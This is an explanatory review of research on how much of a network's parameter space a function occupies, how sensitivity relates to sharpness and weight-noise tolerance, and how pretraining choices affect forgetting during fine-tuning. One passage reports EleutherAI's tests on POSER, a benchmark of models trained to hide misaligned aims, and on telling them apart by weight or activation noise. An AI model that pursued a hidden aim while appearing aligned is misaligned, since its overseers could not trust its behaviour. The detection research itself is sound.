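The obstacle is how transformers combine information. At each position, attention takes a weighted average over all input positions, with weights that add up to one. If the bits are coded as 1 and −1 and a string of 1,000 bits gets equal weights, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.002. A network can compute FIRST, which copies the first bit, by putting nearly all the weight on the first position. But PARITY depends equally on every bit, so a change of about 0.002 has to flip the output.

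Layer normalization can provide the magnification. It takes the list of numbers that represents a position, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, this makes their differences much larger. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) used it in hand-built transformers that compute PARITY exactly. Without layer normalization, the loss on long strings approached one bit per string, the same as random guessing. Adding layer normalization kept the loss the same at every length, provided that ε was zero, where ε is a small constant usually added to the variance to prevent division by zero.

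The magnification makes the network fragile. Suppose the list has only two numbers, a and −a. Normalization turns it into (1, −1) if a is positive and (−1, 1) if a is negative, no matter how small a is. If earlier layers set a to 0.001 for even strings and −0.001 for odd ones, the network gives the right answer on every string. But if a small change to the biases raises a by 0.01, a becomes 0.011 for even strings and 0.009 for odd ones. Both cases then normalize to (1, −1), so the network is wrong on every odd string.

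The same change affects other functions much less. For MAJORITY, which computes whether a string has more ones than zeros, a can be the average of the bits. In a random string of 1,000 bits, the average is typically about 0.03 away from zero, so raising it by 0.01 changes the answer for only about one string in eight. For FIRST, a can be close to 1 or −1, so the change has no effect.

Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers can't avoid this trade-off. Let s be a function's average sensitivity on strings of n bits (the average number of single-bit flips that change the output), and let the "blowup" be, roughly, the largest magnification in each layer multiplied together across layers. Then

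C × (average of blowup²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the weights and H is the number of attention heads. For PARITY, s equals n, and the right-hand side grows from about 5 at 100 bits to about 33 at 10,000. Either the weights or the magnification must therefore grow with the length of the input. For MAJORITY s is about 0.8√n and for FIRST it is 1, so the right-hand side stays small.

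### A floor under sharpness

Their second theorem turns this into a statement about weight changes. Move all the weights a small distance ρ in a random direction, and measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output over all strings. For a function with outputs 1 and −1,

sharpness ≥ s/n − (a term that becomes negligible in wide networks)

in the limit where n goes to infinity first and ρ then goes to zero. The network's width, the length of the list at each position, must be more than 12 times its number of layers, as it is in typical language models.

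For PARITY the floor is about 1, the value we would get if the disturbed network output zero, halfway between the two answers, for every string. For MAJORITY, s/n is about 0.08 at 100 bits and 0.008 at 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. For FIRST it is 1/n. A floor of zero means that this theorem gives no reason for a network to be sharp, but it doesn't prove that the network is flat.

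The proof concerns the biases just before each layer normalization. After a random disturbance, the magnification survives only if the list of numbers is still almost constant. In a wide network this is very unlikely, because the disturbance would have to cancel the existing differences in many directions at once. The disturbed network therefore loses most of its magnification and, with it, most of its sensitivity. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must disagree on many inputs, so the disturbed network no longer computes PARITY. Since this happens near any highly sensitive transformer, such transformers can fill only a small part of parameter space.

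No flat network in this architecture computes PARITY on long strings. This result is stronger than the rescaling examples of Dinh and colleagues, where a flatter network computing the same function always existed.

Any amount of noise, however small, makes PARITY fail once the strings are long enough, but at a fixed length, small enough noise does no harm. To check shorter strings, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and discarded the runs that failed to learn. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. For PARITY, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was close to 1 at 30 bits. It rose by 0.0018 per bit for MAJORITY and by 0.00006 for FIRST.

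They also followed training on 25-bit PARITY. Sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero. It fell somewhat with further training but levelled off far above the values for less sensitive functions. So training can find PARITY at this length despite its small volume, but it ends in a fragile region of parameter space.

A third experiment used functions with no short description. Hahn and Rofin gave each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits a random label and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The trained networks' answers on all 1,024 strings defined new functions that were less sensitive than the originals. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the complete tables of the original and new functions, and those that fitted the new functions were less sharp. The link between sensitivity and sharpness therefore isn't specific to PARITY.

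These theorems concern encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits. The theorems also do not describe training.

### Writing down a running total

Transformers can handle PARITY easily if they can write intermediate results to a scratchpad. After each bit, the network writes 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so for the string 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the current bit, so its average sensitivity is 2 at any string length. Hahn and Rofin prove that the same kind of breakdown into steps works for any task that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do by reading its input once. When they trained a transformer on PARITY with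 a scratchpad, sharpness was low even at about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length.

The function from the string to the final answer is the same in both cases, and so is its shortest program. The cases differ in how much of the input the network has to combine in one step, so a description of the function alone can't determine how fragile the weights will be.

Recurrent networks do something similar without outputting intermediate results. They apply the same weights once per bit, and a single bit of memory can hold the running parity. This is consistent with the large share of random LSTMs that compute PARITY. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) also reports perfect scores on PARITY for trained LSTMs, though not in every run. Hahn and Rofin suspect that the difficulty affects any network that processes its whole input in parallel with a fixed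 number of layers, and that letting the number of steps grow with the input length would fix it.

### FIRST at unlimited length

Kövér and colleagues prove that FIRST, like PARITY, has zero volume on long enough inputs, even though its low average sensitivity would suggest that it is one of the easiest functions for a transformer.

Their theorem depends on how many strings are completely insensitive, meaning that no single flip changes the output. PARITY has none. FIRST has none either, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. MAJORITY has a great many, since one flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Kövér and colleagues consider a transformer with ε = 0, width D and L layers, whose weights are drawn at random from a bounded region. With probability one, once the input length n is large enough, the transformer has at least

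n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

insensitive strings. Functions with fewer than this therefore fill a set of measure zero, which means that a random draw will almost surely miss it. This isn't because most functions have many such strings. If we chose a function by flipping a coin for every string, we would expect it to have just one.

The proof requires a margin, meaning that the network's output must be at least some fixed amount ξ when the answer is yes and at most −ξ when it is no. A flip that changes the answer therefore has to move the output by at least 2ξ. Kövér and colleagues show that, for any given string, the weights that produce very strong magnification occupy a tiny region. Outside that region, the effect of a typical flip shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer and eventually falls below 2ξ.

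An example with attention shows how this affects FIRST. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score. If the first position's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any one of them. That is 96% of the total in a string of 1,000 bits, but only 2% in a string of a million bits, because there are so many other positions. To keep its share, the first position would need a score advantage that grows like the logarithm of the length, but the model's parameters are fixed.

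This problem doesn't arise for a network trained on strings of 100 bits, and Kövér and colleagues found that all the transformers they trained on FIRST at that length learned it perfectly. By their formula, 100 bits is also too short for the theorem to apply to a network of ordinary size. For a network with a width of 128 and two layers, the theorem would require about 10^53 insensitive strings, but only about 10^30 strings of 100 bits exist. The theorem can't apply to such a network unless the strings have more than 200 bits, or more than 500 for a network with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. The true thresholds could be much higher.

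At any fixed length, a network that computes FIRST with some margin will still compute it after a small enough change to its weights, so the set of weights that compute FIRST has a volume greater than zero. The same is true of PARITY. The zero in the theorem is the volume of the set of weights that work at every length.

The theorem does not cover MAJORITY, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY has a positive volume even at unlimited length. One reason to doubt this is that a slight change to the biases could make a network switch its answer at 50.1% ones instead of 50%. That would make no difference on strings of 100 bits, but on random strings of a million bits the network would be wrong nearly half the time. Practical transformers also use a small positive ε, which caps the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that no setting of the weights can then compute a function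 with a fixed margin on all long inputs, unless the function depends only on the input's length. At unlimited length, the theorems may therefore not separate simple functions from complex ones at all, and comparisons at practical lengths are more useful.

### What a large volume requires in a transformer

The table compares the three functions on strings of 100 bits. The last column gives the results that Kövér and colleagues obtained by training on 10,000 strings.

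| Function | Average sensitivity | Insensitive strings | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100 | none | no |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | about 84% | yes |
| FIRST | 1 | none | yes |

All three have very short programs, so description length can't explain the last column. The number of insensitive strings can't either, because it groups FIRST with PARITY. Average sensitivity matches both that column and the sharpness that Hahn and Rofin measured on shorter strings. Learning is only indirect evidence about volume, but results from random transformers are consistent with it. Kövér and colleagues found that nearly all 100-bit strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity under each of four common methods of drawing the weights.

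Low sensitivity alone does not give a particular function a large volume. The earlier function, whose coin-flip answers depend on only ten of its 100 input bits, is less sensitive than MAJORITY. But its table of answers takes about 1,024 bits, so the simplicity-bias bound limits its share of parameter space to roughly 2^(−1,024), ignoring constants. To fill a large part of a transformer's parameter space, a function needs both a short description and low sensitivity.

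It's unclear how far this carries over from bit strings to text. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* also measured how often replacing a word in a film review changed whether a network classified the review as positive. Transformers and LSTMs both learned less sensitive functions first, as they did on bit strings, but on these reviews the transformers didn't end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

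If the pattern holds for language, different parts of honesty could occupy very different volumes of parameter space. Reporting a remembered fact correctly depends on a few words of the question, which makes it more like FIRST. Keeping a long account free of contradictions could depend on many earlier statements at once, which would make it more like PARITY, unless the model can check them one at a time in writing.

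## Whether a large volume means tolerance of random weight noise

A function can fill half of parameter space, and noise can still easily disrupt it. Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 1 and computes some function whenever that weight is below 0.5. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a weight in that region, the network still computes the function about 99% of the time. Now suppose the network instead computes the function on every other thousandth of the range (0 to 0.001, 0.002 to 0.003, and so on). The function still fills half of the range, but after the same noise the network computes it only about half the time.

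The usual ways of measuring total volume can't distinguish these two cases, because the random draws of Valle Pérez and colleagues and the counts by Pakman and colleagues both add up parameter settings regardless of where they lie.

### Mutations in RNA and proteins

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem more directly. Their counterpart of the parameter-function map takes a genotype, such as a sequence of RNA letters, to a phenotype, such as the shape the molecule folds into. A phenotype's frequency is the share of genotypes that produce it, which corresponds to total volume. Its robustness is the fraction of single-letter changes that leave it the same, averaged over the genotypes that produce it. *Robustness and Stability of Spin Glass Ground States to Perturbed Interactions* (2020) points out that robustness is a counterpart of sensitivity in computer science. For a network,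 the corresponding changes would be to the weights rather than to the input.

Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, studied three genotype-phenotype maps. These modeled RNA folding, simplified proteins folding on a grid, and square tiles assembling into clusters, which represents how proteins join together. They compared each map with a shuffled version, in which every phenotype kept its number of genotypes but the genotypes were assigned at random. In a shuffled map, a mutation is equivalent to picking a new genotype at random, so a phenotype's robustness equals its frequency. In the real maps, robustness rose very roughly with the logarithm of frequency, and for rare phenotypes it was several orders of magnitude higher than in the shuffled maps.

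To see where a logarithm could come from, suppose a phenotype requires particular letters at c of an RNA molecule's 12 positions and allows any of the four letters at the rest. Its frequency is then 4^(−c). Its robustness is the probability that a mutation hits a free position and is therefore harmless, which is (12 − c)/12. Making the phenotype four times rarer lowers its robustness by only 1/12. Such phenotypes reach the upper limit on robustness given in *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding, Spin Glasses* (2023). The table compares that limit with the shuffled case.

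| Share of genotypes | Robustness if shuffled | Highest possible robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 92% |
| 1/64 | 1.6% | 75% |
| 1/4,096 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1/262,144 | 0.0004% | 25% |

In many real maps, robustness follows the same trend as the last column, but with lower values. When a genotype can produce several phenotypes with different probabilities, the logarithmic trend holds only at larger frequencies, and robustness is proportional to frequency at smaller ones.

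Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about idle neurons has the same form. In the earlier example of a student network with 1,100 weights, a simple function fixed 130 weights and left 970 free. Changing one random weight is therefore harmless at least 88% of the time, even though the function might fill as little as 2^(−260) of parameter space. But weight noise acts on every weight at once. If each weight has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that all 130 fixed weights stay the same is about one in a million.

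Greenbury and colleagues found a similar decline when they made several mutations together. Average robustness fell below that of the shuffled map after seven mutations in a 12-letter RNA molecule and after five in a 24-unit protein chain. The advantage over random scattering therefore holds only near the starting point, and rounding every weight may move a network well beyond that range.

The biological maps also show that a phenotype's genotypes rarely form a single region. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2013) counted the pieces that single mutations can't connect in *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*. The genotypes for the 57 shapes of 12-letter RNA fell into 645 pieces, and those for 13 tile clusters fell into 1,347. One cause in RNA is that reversing a bond between the letters C and G requires changing both letters, and the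 first change breaks the bond. The genotypes for a shape with n such bonds split into about 2^n pieces, often of similar size.

Neural networks have separate copies of a function too, because hidden neurons can swap places. These copies add to the function's total volume, but they don't make any one copy more tolerant of noise.

Nobody seems to have measured how robustness varies with frequency for the functions of a neural network. That would require drawing many parameter settings for each function, disturbing them at random, and recording how often the function stays the same. The nearest measurement is in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, which used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. The study estimated the functions' total volumes from 100 million random draws, then trained the network many times on all 128 input combinations and measured the sharpness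 of the 1,000 functions that training reached most often. Functions with larger volumes were generally flatter, and the constant functions, which have the largest volume, were the flattest.

We would expect this pattern from the biological maps, but the 1,000 functions were all common ones, and most gave the same answer to nearly every input. The researchers also measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find within a tiny box around the trained weights. That is a worst case at the point where training stopped, whereas robustness in the biological maps is an average over random changes and over all the genotypes.

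### Equal volumes, unequal damage

Even for a single region, volume and noise tolerance are different quantities. Take a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl in two weights,

½(h₁w₁² + h₂w₂²),

where h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures. The region where the loss is below ε is an ellipse of area 2πε/√(h₁h₂), so its size depends on the product of the curvatures. Noise with standard deviation σ in both weights raises the loss by ½σ²(h₁ + h₂) on average, which depends on their sum.

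Curvatures of (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have the same product, so their low-loss regions have equal areas. With ε = 0.01, the first region is a disc of radius 0.14. The second extends 1.4 in one direction and only 0.014 in the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.50 in the second. If we lower the smaller curvature from 0.01 to 0.0001, the second region becomes ten times as large as the disc, but the noise still raises the loss 50 times as much.

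Among bowls of equal volume, random weight noise raises the loss least in a round one, and stretching the bowl can make the increase arbitrarily larger. A large volume therefore doesn't guarantee any particular tolerance of noise.

When there are many weights, two regions can differ enormously in volume but barely in noise tolerance. Suppose one region is 1% wider than another in each of a million directions. Its volume is then about 10^4,321 times as large, so its function can be far more likely to turn up in a random draw, but the same noise raises the loss only about 2% less.

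### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume in real networks by adapting an earlier method. The basic version works like this:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Starting from the trained weights, find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's outputs have changed by more than a set limit.
3. Raise this distance to the power n, where n is the number of parameters, and multiply by a constant to get a volume. (If the weights have a normal distribution, an integral along the line replaces this step.)
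4. Average the results over many directions.

They measured the change in outputs with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same. Their usual limit was 0.01 nats, a small change.

This method is right on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too low. Suppose there are a million directions, half with a curvature of 100 and half with a curvature of 0.01, and the limit on the loss is ½. The low-loss region extends 0.1 along the steep axes and 10 along the flat ones, so it has the same volume as a ball of radius 1. But a random direction has a small component along nearly every axis, including the steep ones, so it reaches the edge of the region at a distance of about 0.14. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 10^850,000. Directions that lie almost entirely along flat axes would make up the difference, but they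 are too rare for random sampling ever to find one.

Adding random noise to the weights moves them in a random direction, so the distance found in the second step of the method directly measures noise tolerance. The uncorrected estimate is therefore a better guide to noise tolerance than to volume.

To get closer to the true volume, Scherlis and Belrose sampled flat directions more often, then corrected the estimate for this oversampling. They identified these directions from records kept by Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The method has at most a one in 10^m chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude, so they could treat larger estimates as more accurate. This approach raised the estimates substantially, but they still don't know how close these are to the true volume.

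For Pythia 31M, the estimated volume of one in 10^360,000,000 is equivalent to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits computers usually use to store one. The estimate may be far below the true volume. Training may also have moved the weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces. A neighbourhood there has a low probability even if it is wide, which is another way volume can differ from noise tolerance.

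They then compared two image networks with 3.4 million parameters, both trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally. The other was "poisoned" by also rewarding poor performance on a separate set of images during training, so it fitted the ordinary training images but generalized worse. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume, both with and without the correction. The uncorrected comparison is more relevant to noise but less reliable, because a single unusual direction dominated the estimate for the normally trained network.

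For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on new images and on the poison set diverged sharply. Pythia's local volume also shrank during training, rapidly at first and then smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had expected this, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe.

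One result appears to conflict with singular learning theory. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on the change in outputs, Pythia's local volume grew roughly as the limit raised to the power n/2, which is about 15 million, as if the bowl were curved in every direction. In singular learning theory, this exponent is the local learning coefficient λ, which Urdshals and colleagues estimated to be only in the hundreds for Pythia models. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measured changes in outputs instead of training loss, or because the normal distribution limits how much flat directions can contribute.

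The sampling method may be a third reason. If the loss on a square is w₁², quadrupling ε doubles the true area of the low-loss strip. But the distance to the edge also doubles along most lines from the centre, so an estimate based on squared distances quadruples. With n weights, such an estimate could grow as ε^(n/2) even if most directions were flat. The observed slope is therefore weak evidence against a low λ.

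### Different optimizers, different sharpness

Training reaches only one of the many weight settings that produce a function, and which one depends on the optimizer, the method that adjusts the weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* tested this on two image tasks, separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST and cars from cats in CIFAR-10. The researchers added varying numbers of mislabelled images during training to get networks that fitted the same training images but differed on new ones. They defined each network's function by its answers on the training and test images, and estimated the function's total volume with the formula for infinitely wide networks.

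With plain SGD, networks whose functions had larger volumes got more test images right. They also tended to be flatter, though this relationship was much weaker. With Adam or Entropy-SGD, sharpness was no longer correlated with volume or accuracy in the smaller of the two architectures tested. This is especially surprising for Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions. Volume still predicted accuracy just as well, and the networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. In ResNet-50, a much larger image network, switching to Adam had less effect on the relationship with sharpness.

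Sharpness also depended on how long training lasted. One MNIST network made no training errors after 140 passes through the data. As training continued, its function stayed the same, and so did the total volume of that function, but its sharpness kept falling because the loss could still decrease.

The researchers later rescaled this network's layers by a factor of 5.9, the kind of change that Dinh and colleagues had used to make a network arbitrarily sharp. Sharpness jumped but soon fell with further training, and the network returned to nearly the same function. Ordinary training apparently tends to move away from such extreme settings, so a developer is unlikely to end up with one by accident.

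This is good evidence that volume doesn't determine sharpness, but weaker evidence about the effect of random noise. Suppose a bowl has a million directions with curvature 1, and we raise one curvature to 100. The worst small step does 100 times as much damage, but the average damage from random noise rises by only 0.01%. Adam might produce networks with a few very steep directions that random noise would hardly ever point along. Testing this would require adding random noise to the same networks while holding the function's volume fixed.

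### More data, less room

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied how these regions change as the training set grows. They used the uncorrected method with 500 random directions per network, so their results reflect noise tolerance at least as much as volume. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights and set the region's edge at the point where the training loss reached 0.1.

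They first compared two networks on the same 60 MNIST images, one trained on only those images and the other on all 60,000. The first network's weights could move further in random directions before its loss on the 60 images passed the limit. The second network was therefore sharper, but it was much better at classifying new images.

They also measured each network on its own training set. The farthest a network could move before reaching the limit shrank as a power of the number of training images. The table applies their fitted exponents to a thousandfold increase in data, from 0.1% of each dataset to all of it.

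| Data and network | Remaining distance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 28% | 67.5% to 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 55% | 70.5% to 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 8% | 63.9% to 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 10% | 19.7% to 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20% | 23.0% to 75.5% |

In every row, networks trained on more data generalized better but tolerated less noise. The drop in tolerance is modest compared with the change in volume. If the region around a network with a million weights shrinks to 28% of its width in every direction, its volume shrinks by a factor of about 10^550,000.

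These results are consistent with the poisoning experiments. Fan and colleagues found that adding mislabelled images also shrank the region, and by more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original training set were enough to make a noticeable difference. The researchers also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that lowers the highest loss near the current weights. On a fixed dataset, this gave larger regions and modestly better accuracy. So among networks trained on the same data, flatter ones often generalize better, but a network can also be flat because it was trained on little data.

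Training didn't always find the largest region. Fan and colleagues also trained networks to classify points on a spiral and to do arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, their networks sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. They suggest there may be many such small regions, with a large combined volume. That would be a neural network version of the scattered slivers, but they didn't count the regions, and the differences in size were no larger than the variation between training runs.

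The arithmetic task also gave the clearest case of a simple solution that tolerates little noise. Fan and colleagues trained a network on about a third of the problems. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, its training loss hardly changed, but its accuracy on new problems rose sharply, a delayed generalization called grokking. The region around the weights shrank steadily throughout training, including the long stretch before accuracy improved.

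Earlier work found that networks that grok this kind of task end up using a simple method based on its cyclic structure, and compression experiments suggested that their complexity falls as they learn it. Fan and colleagues conclude that the final networks are simple but not flat. Since the complexity measurements come from other studies, it would be worth measuring complexity and flatness in the same network. If the result holds, a network can lose noise tolerance as it replaces a memorized table with a short rule.

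### Aligned and misaligned models under noise

If a hidden aim makes a model's behaviour more complex, weight noise might disturb that model more than it would disturb an honest one. EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method, tested this on POSER, a benchmark of language models trained to be aligned or misaligned. One of the aligned models was a "truth-teller".

On average, random changes to the weights altered the misaligned models' outputs slightly less than the aligned models', but measuring this effect was a poor way to tell the two groups apart. Random changes to the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, distinguished the groups much better, and large changes disturbed the misaligned models more. This contrast between weight and activation noise remained when EleutherAI changed only the weights in the layer where it had changed the activations,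 so tolerance of one kind of noise doesn't imply tolerance of the other.

The group also tried to use local volume to detect unusual inputs. This method scored 0.38, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best method based on activations scored about 0.76.

Separately, EleutherAI measured the local volumes of networks with random weights. Based on work by Teney and colleagues, it expected networks with more layers or larger weights to compute more complex functions and so have smaller local volumes, but it found no such pattern. It also trained networks on addition with numbers that wrap around. ReLU networks and GELU networks, which use a smoother variant of the ReLU neuron, had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

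EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this work. It argues that individual parameters have no meaning of their own, and now studies how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

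## Whether tolerance of noise predicts what survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that lower the loss on the new examples, and the old behaviour may be especially sensitive to changes in some of those directions. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still lose an old ability after brief fine-tuning, a loss researchers call forgetting.

### A random step and the worst step

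Let Δ be the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and let H be the Hessian of the old loss, such as a language model's loss on its pretraining text. If the changes are small, the old loss rises by about

∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where ∇L is the slope of the old loss at the starting weights. After long pretraining this slope is close to zero, so Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate forgetting from the second term, ½ΔᵀHΔ. It equals half the squared length of the change, multiplied by the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the change.

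The average curvature in a random direction is the trace of H (the sum of the curvatures along all its axes) divided by the number of weights. Suppose a network has a million weights, a trace of 1,000, and a largest eigenvalue (the curvature along the steepest axis) of 50. A random step of length 1 raises the old loss by about 0.0005. A step of the same length along the steepest axis raises it by 25, or 50,000 times as much.

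Fine-tuning can do a lot of damage without closely following the steepest axis. If the step's component along that axis is only a tenth of the step's length, that component alone adds 0.25, or 500 times the damage of a random step. A test with Gaussian noise could easily miss this damage.

The estimate becomes inaccurate when the weights move far enough for the curvature to change. At u = 1 and v = 2, the two-weight network that outputs uvx has zero curvature in the direction where v falls by 2 for every 1 that u rises, so the estimate predicts no damage in that direction. A short move, to u = 1.1 and v = 1.8, raises the squared error by only 0.0004, but a longer move, to u = 2 and v = 0, makes the network always output zero, which raises the error to 4.

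The estimate can also be too high. A language model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 10.8, so we shouldn't take the predicted rise of 25 literally. Watts and colleagues compared the estimate with actual forgetting in small versions of OLMo, a family of open language models, after fine-tuning on code, and found that it was usually too high. The estimate was close when the fine-tuning steps were small, and got worse with larger steps and longer pretraining.

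Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature along the direction that training takes. They try larger and larger steps in that direction until the loss goes up. If this happens at a step size of η, they report a curvature of 2/η. The measurement usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss, so it works on models for which finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue would take too much compute.

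They also applied the idea across two tasks by measuring the curvature of the pretraining loss while training the model on another task. Mixing more pretraining text into the new data lowered this curvature and helped the model stay in its original low-loss region. Models that stayed in the region scored better on general knowledge questions but worse on maths problems than models that left it.

### Longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile

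If noise tolerance predicts what survives fine-tuning, a change to pretraining that affects one should affect the other. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) varied the length of pretraining from 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, using models with 15 to 90 million parameters. In one experiment they then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the weights' starting values. In the other they fine-tuned the models on tasks such as maths, code and question answering, using the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) for every length of pretraining.

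In both experiments, the longer the models had been pretrained, the more their predictions of web text worsened. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Longer pretraining also improves the original model, so at first the altered model improves too. Eventually the extra damage outweighs the improvement, and further pretraining gives a worse final model. This happened sooner with larger noise or a higher learning rate. It still happened for four of six fine-tuning tasks when the researchers used the learning rate that gave the best performance on each task.

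OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on science questions, and its overall performance was roughly level with that of a version pretrained on half as many tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

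*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning OLMo on maths problems less stable, although it made fine-tuning small vision models more stable. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that overtrained models have larger loss gradients in a second stage of pretraining, which may mean that they sit in a steeper part of parameter space.

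Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network made of two matrices multiplied together. The network learns the independent patterns in its data, or features, one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Suppose it has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s² but adds at least 0.5s to the damage from noise. For a feature of strength 1, the gain of 1 outweighs the added damage of about 0.5, but for a feature of strength 0.1, the gain is only 0.01 and the added damage is about 0.05.

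Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this model. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength 0.1 and the new task needs it at 0.5. If pretraining stopped before the network learned the feature, its strength stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, and the feature contributes 0.01 to the loss on the old task. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning raises its strength to 0.5, and that contribution becomes 0.16. The extra pretraining makes the final network worse at the old task, but also allows the network to learn the new one.

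In this model, simplicity and robustness go together because a network with fewer features computes a simpler map and tolerates more noise. But the network is simpler only because it has learned less, so a developer can't gain robustness this way without losing some capability.

### Sharpness or lack of room

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of η, the steepest curvature, or sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hover there. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would therefore let sharpness rise from about 200 to about 2,000. Language models are trained with more complicated methods, but Kalra and colleagues found a similar rise when the learning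 rate fell. They also found that sharpness increased during training in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so this increase alone may not be enough to make the fine-tuned model worse.

What survives fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on the new data. At higher learning rates, the models lost more of their general abilities and their internal activations changed more. Early in fine-tuning, doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in the activations but less than doubled the improvement in the loss. If the improvement were 1.5 times as large, for example, the larger steps would change the activations about a third more for the same improvement.

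Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, offer a different explanation, that overtrained models run out of capacity. A language model can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, so a small model trained on enough text has little room left for anything new. They compared two models with 6 million parameters, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then taught both more Spanish while penalizing changes to their other predictions. The first model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some English.

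At the same pretraining loss, larger models also forgot less, which could help explain why Springer and colleagues saw no decline in the 7-billion-parameter model. The sharpness and storage explanations are compatible, and Marek and colleagues themselves found that higher learning rates in pretraining and lower ones in fine-tuning reduced forgetting. But flattening a minimum would only help with forgetting caused by sharpness. It can't add storage space to a model that has none left.

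### Pretraining for flatter minima

Watts and colleagues tested the sharpness explanation by making the minima flatter and measuring what happened to forgetting. They did this in three ways:

- They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Fan and colleagues had also tried.
- They raised the peak learning rate.
- They shortened the final period in which the learning rate falls.

They trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters in more than 80 pretraining runs, then did about 3,500 fine-tuning runs. All three changes reduced forgetting for a given amount of learning on the new task. The largest reduction they highlight came from a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised its loss on web text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting.

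The same changes also made the models more tolerant of Gaussian noise and of rounding to 4 bits. This is the best evidence that the different kinds of robustness are related, because the researchers changed the training and all of them improved together. SAM's advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it wasn't simply acting like a shorter training run. The curvature along the direction that fine-tuning took rose as pretraining went on, but it rose more slowly with SAM, and higher peak learning rates also lowered it.

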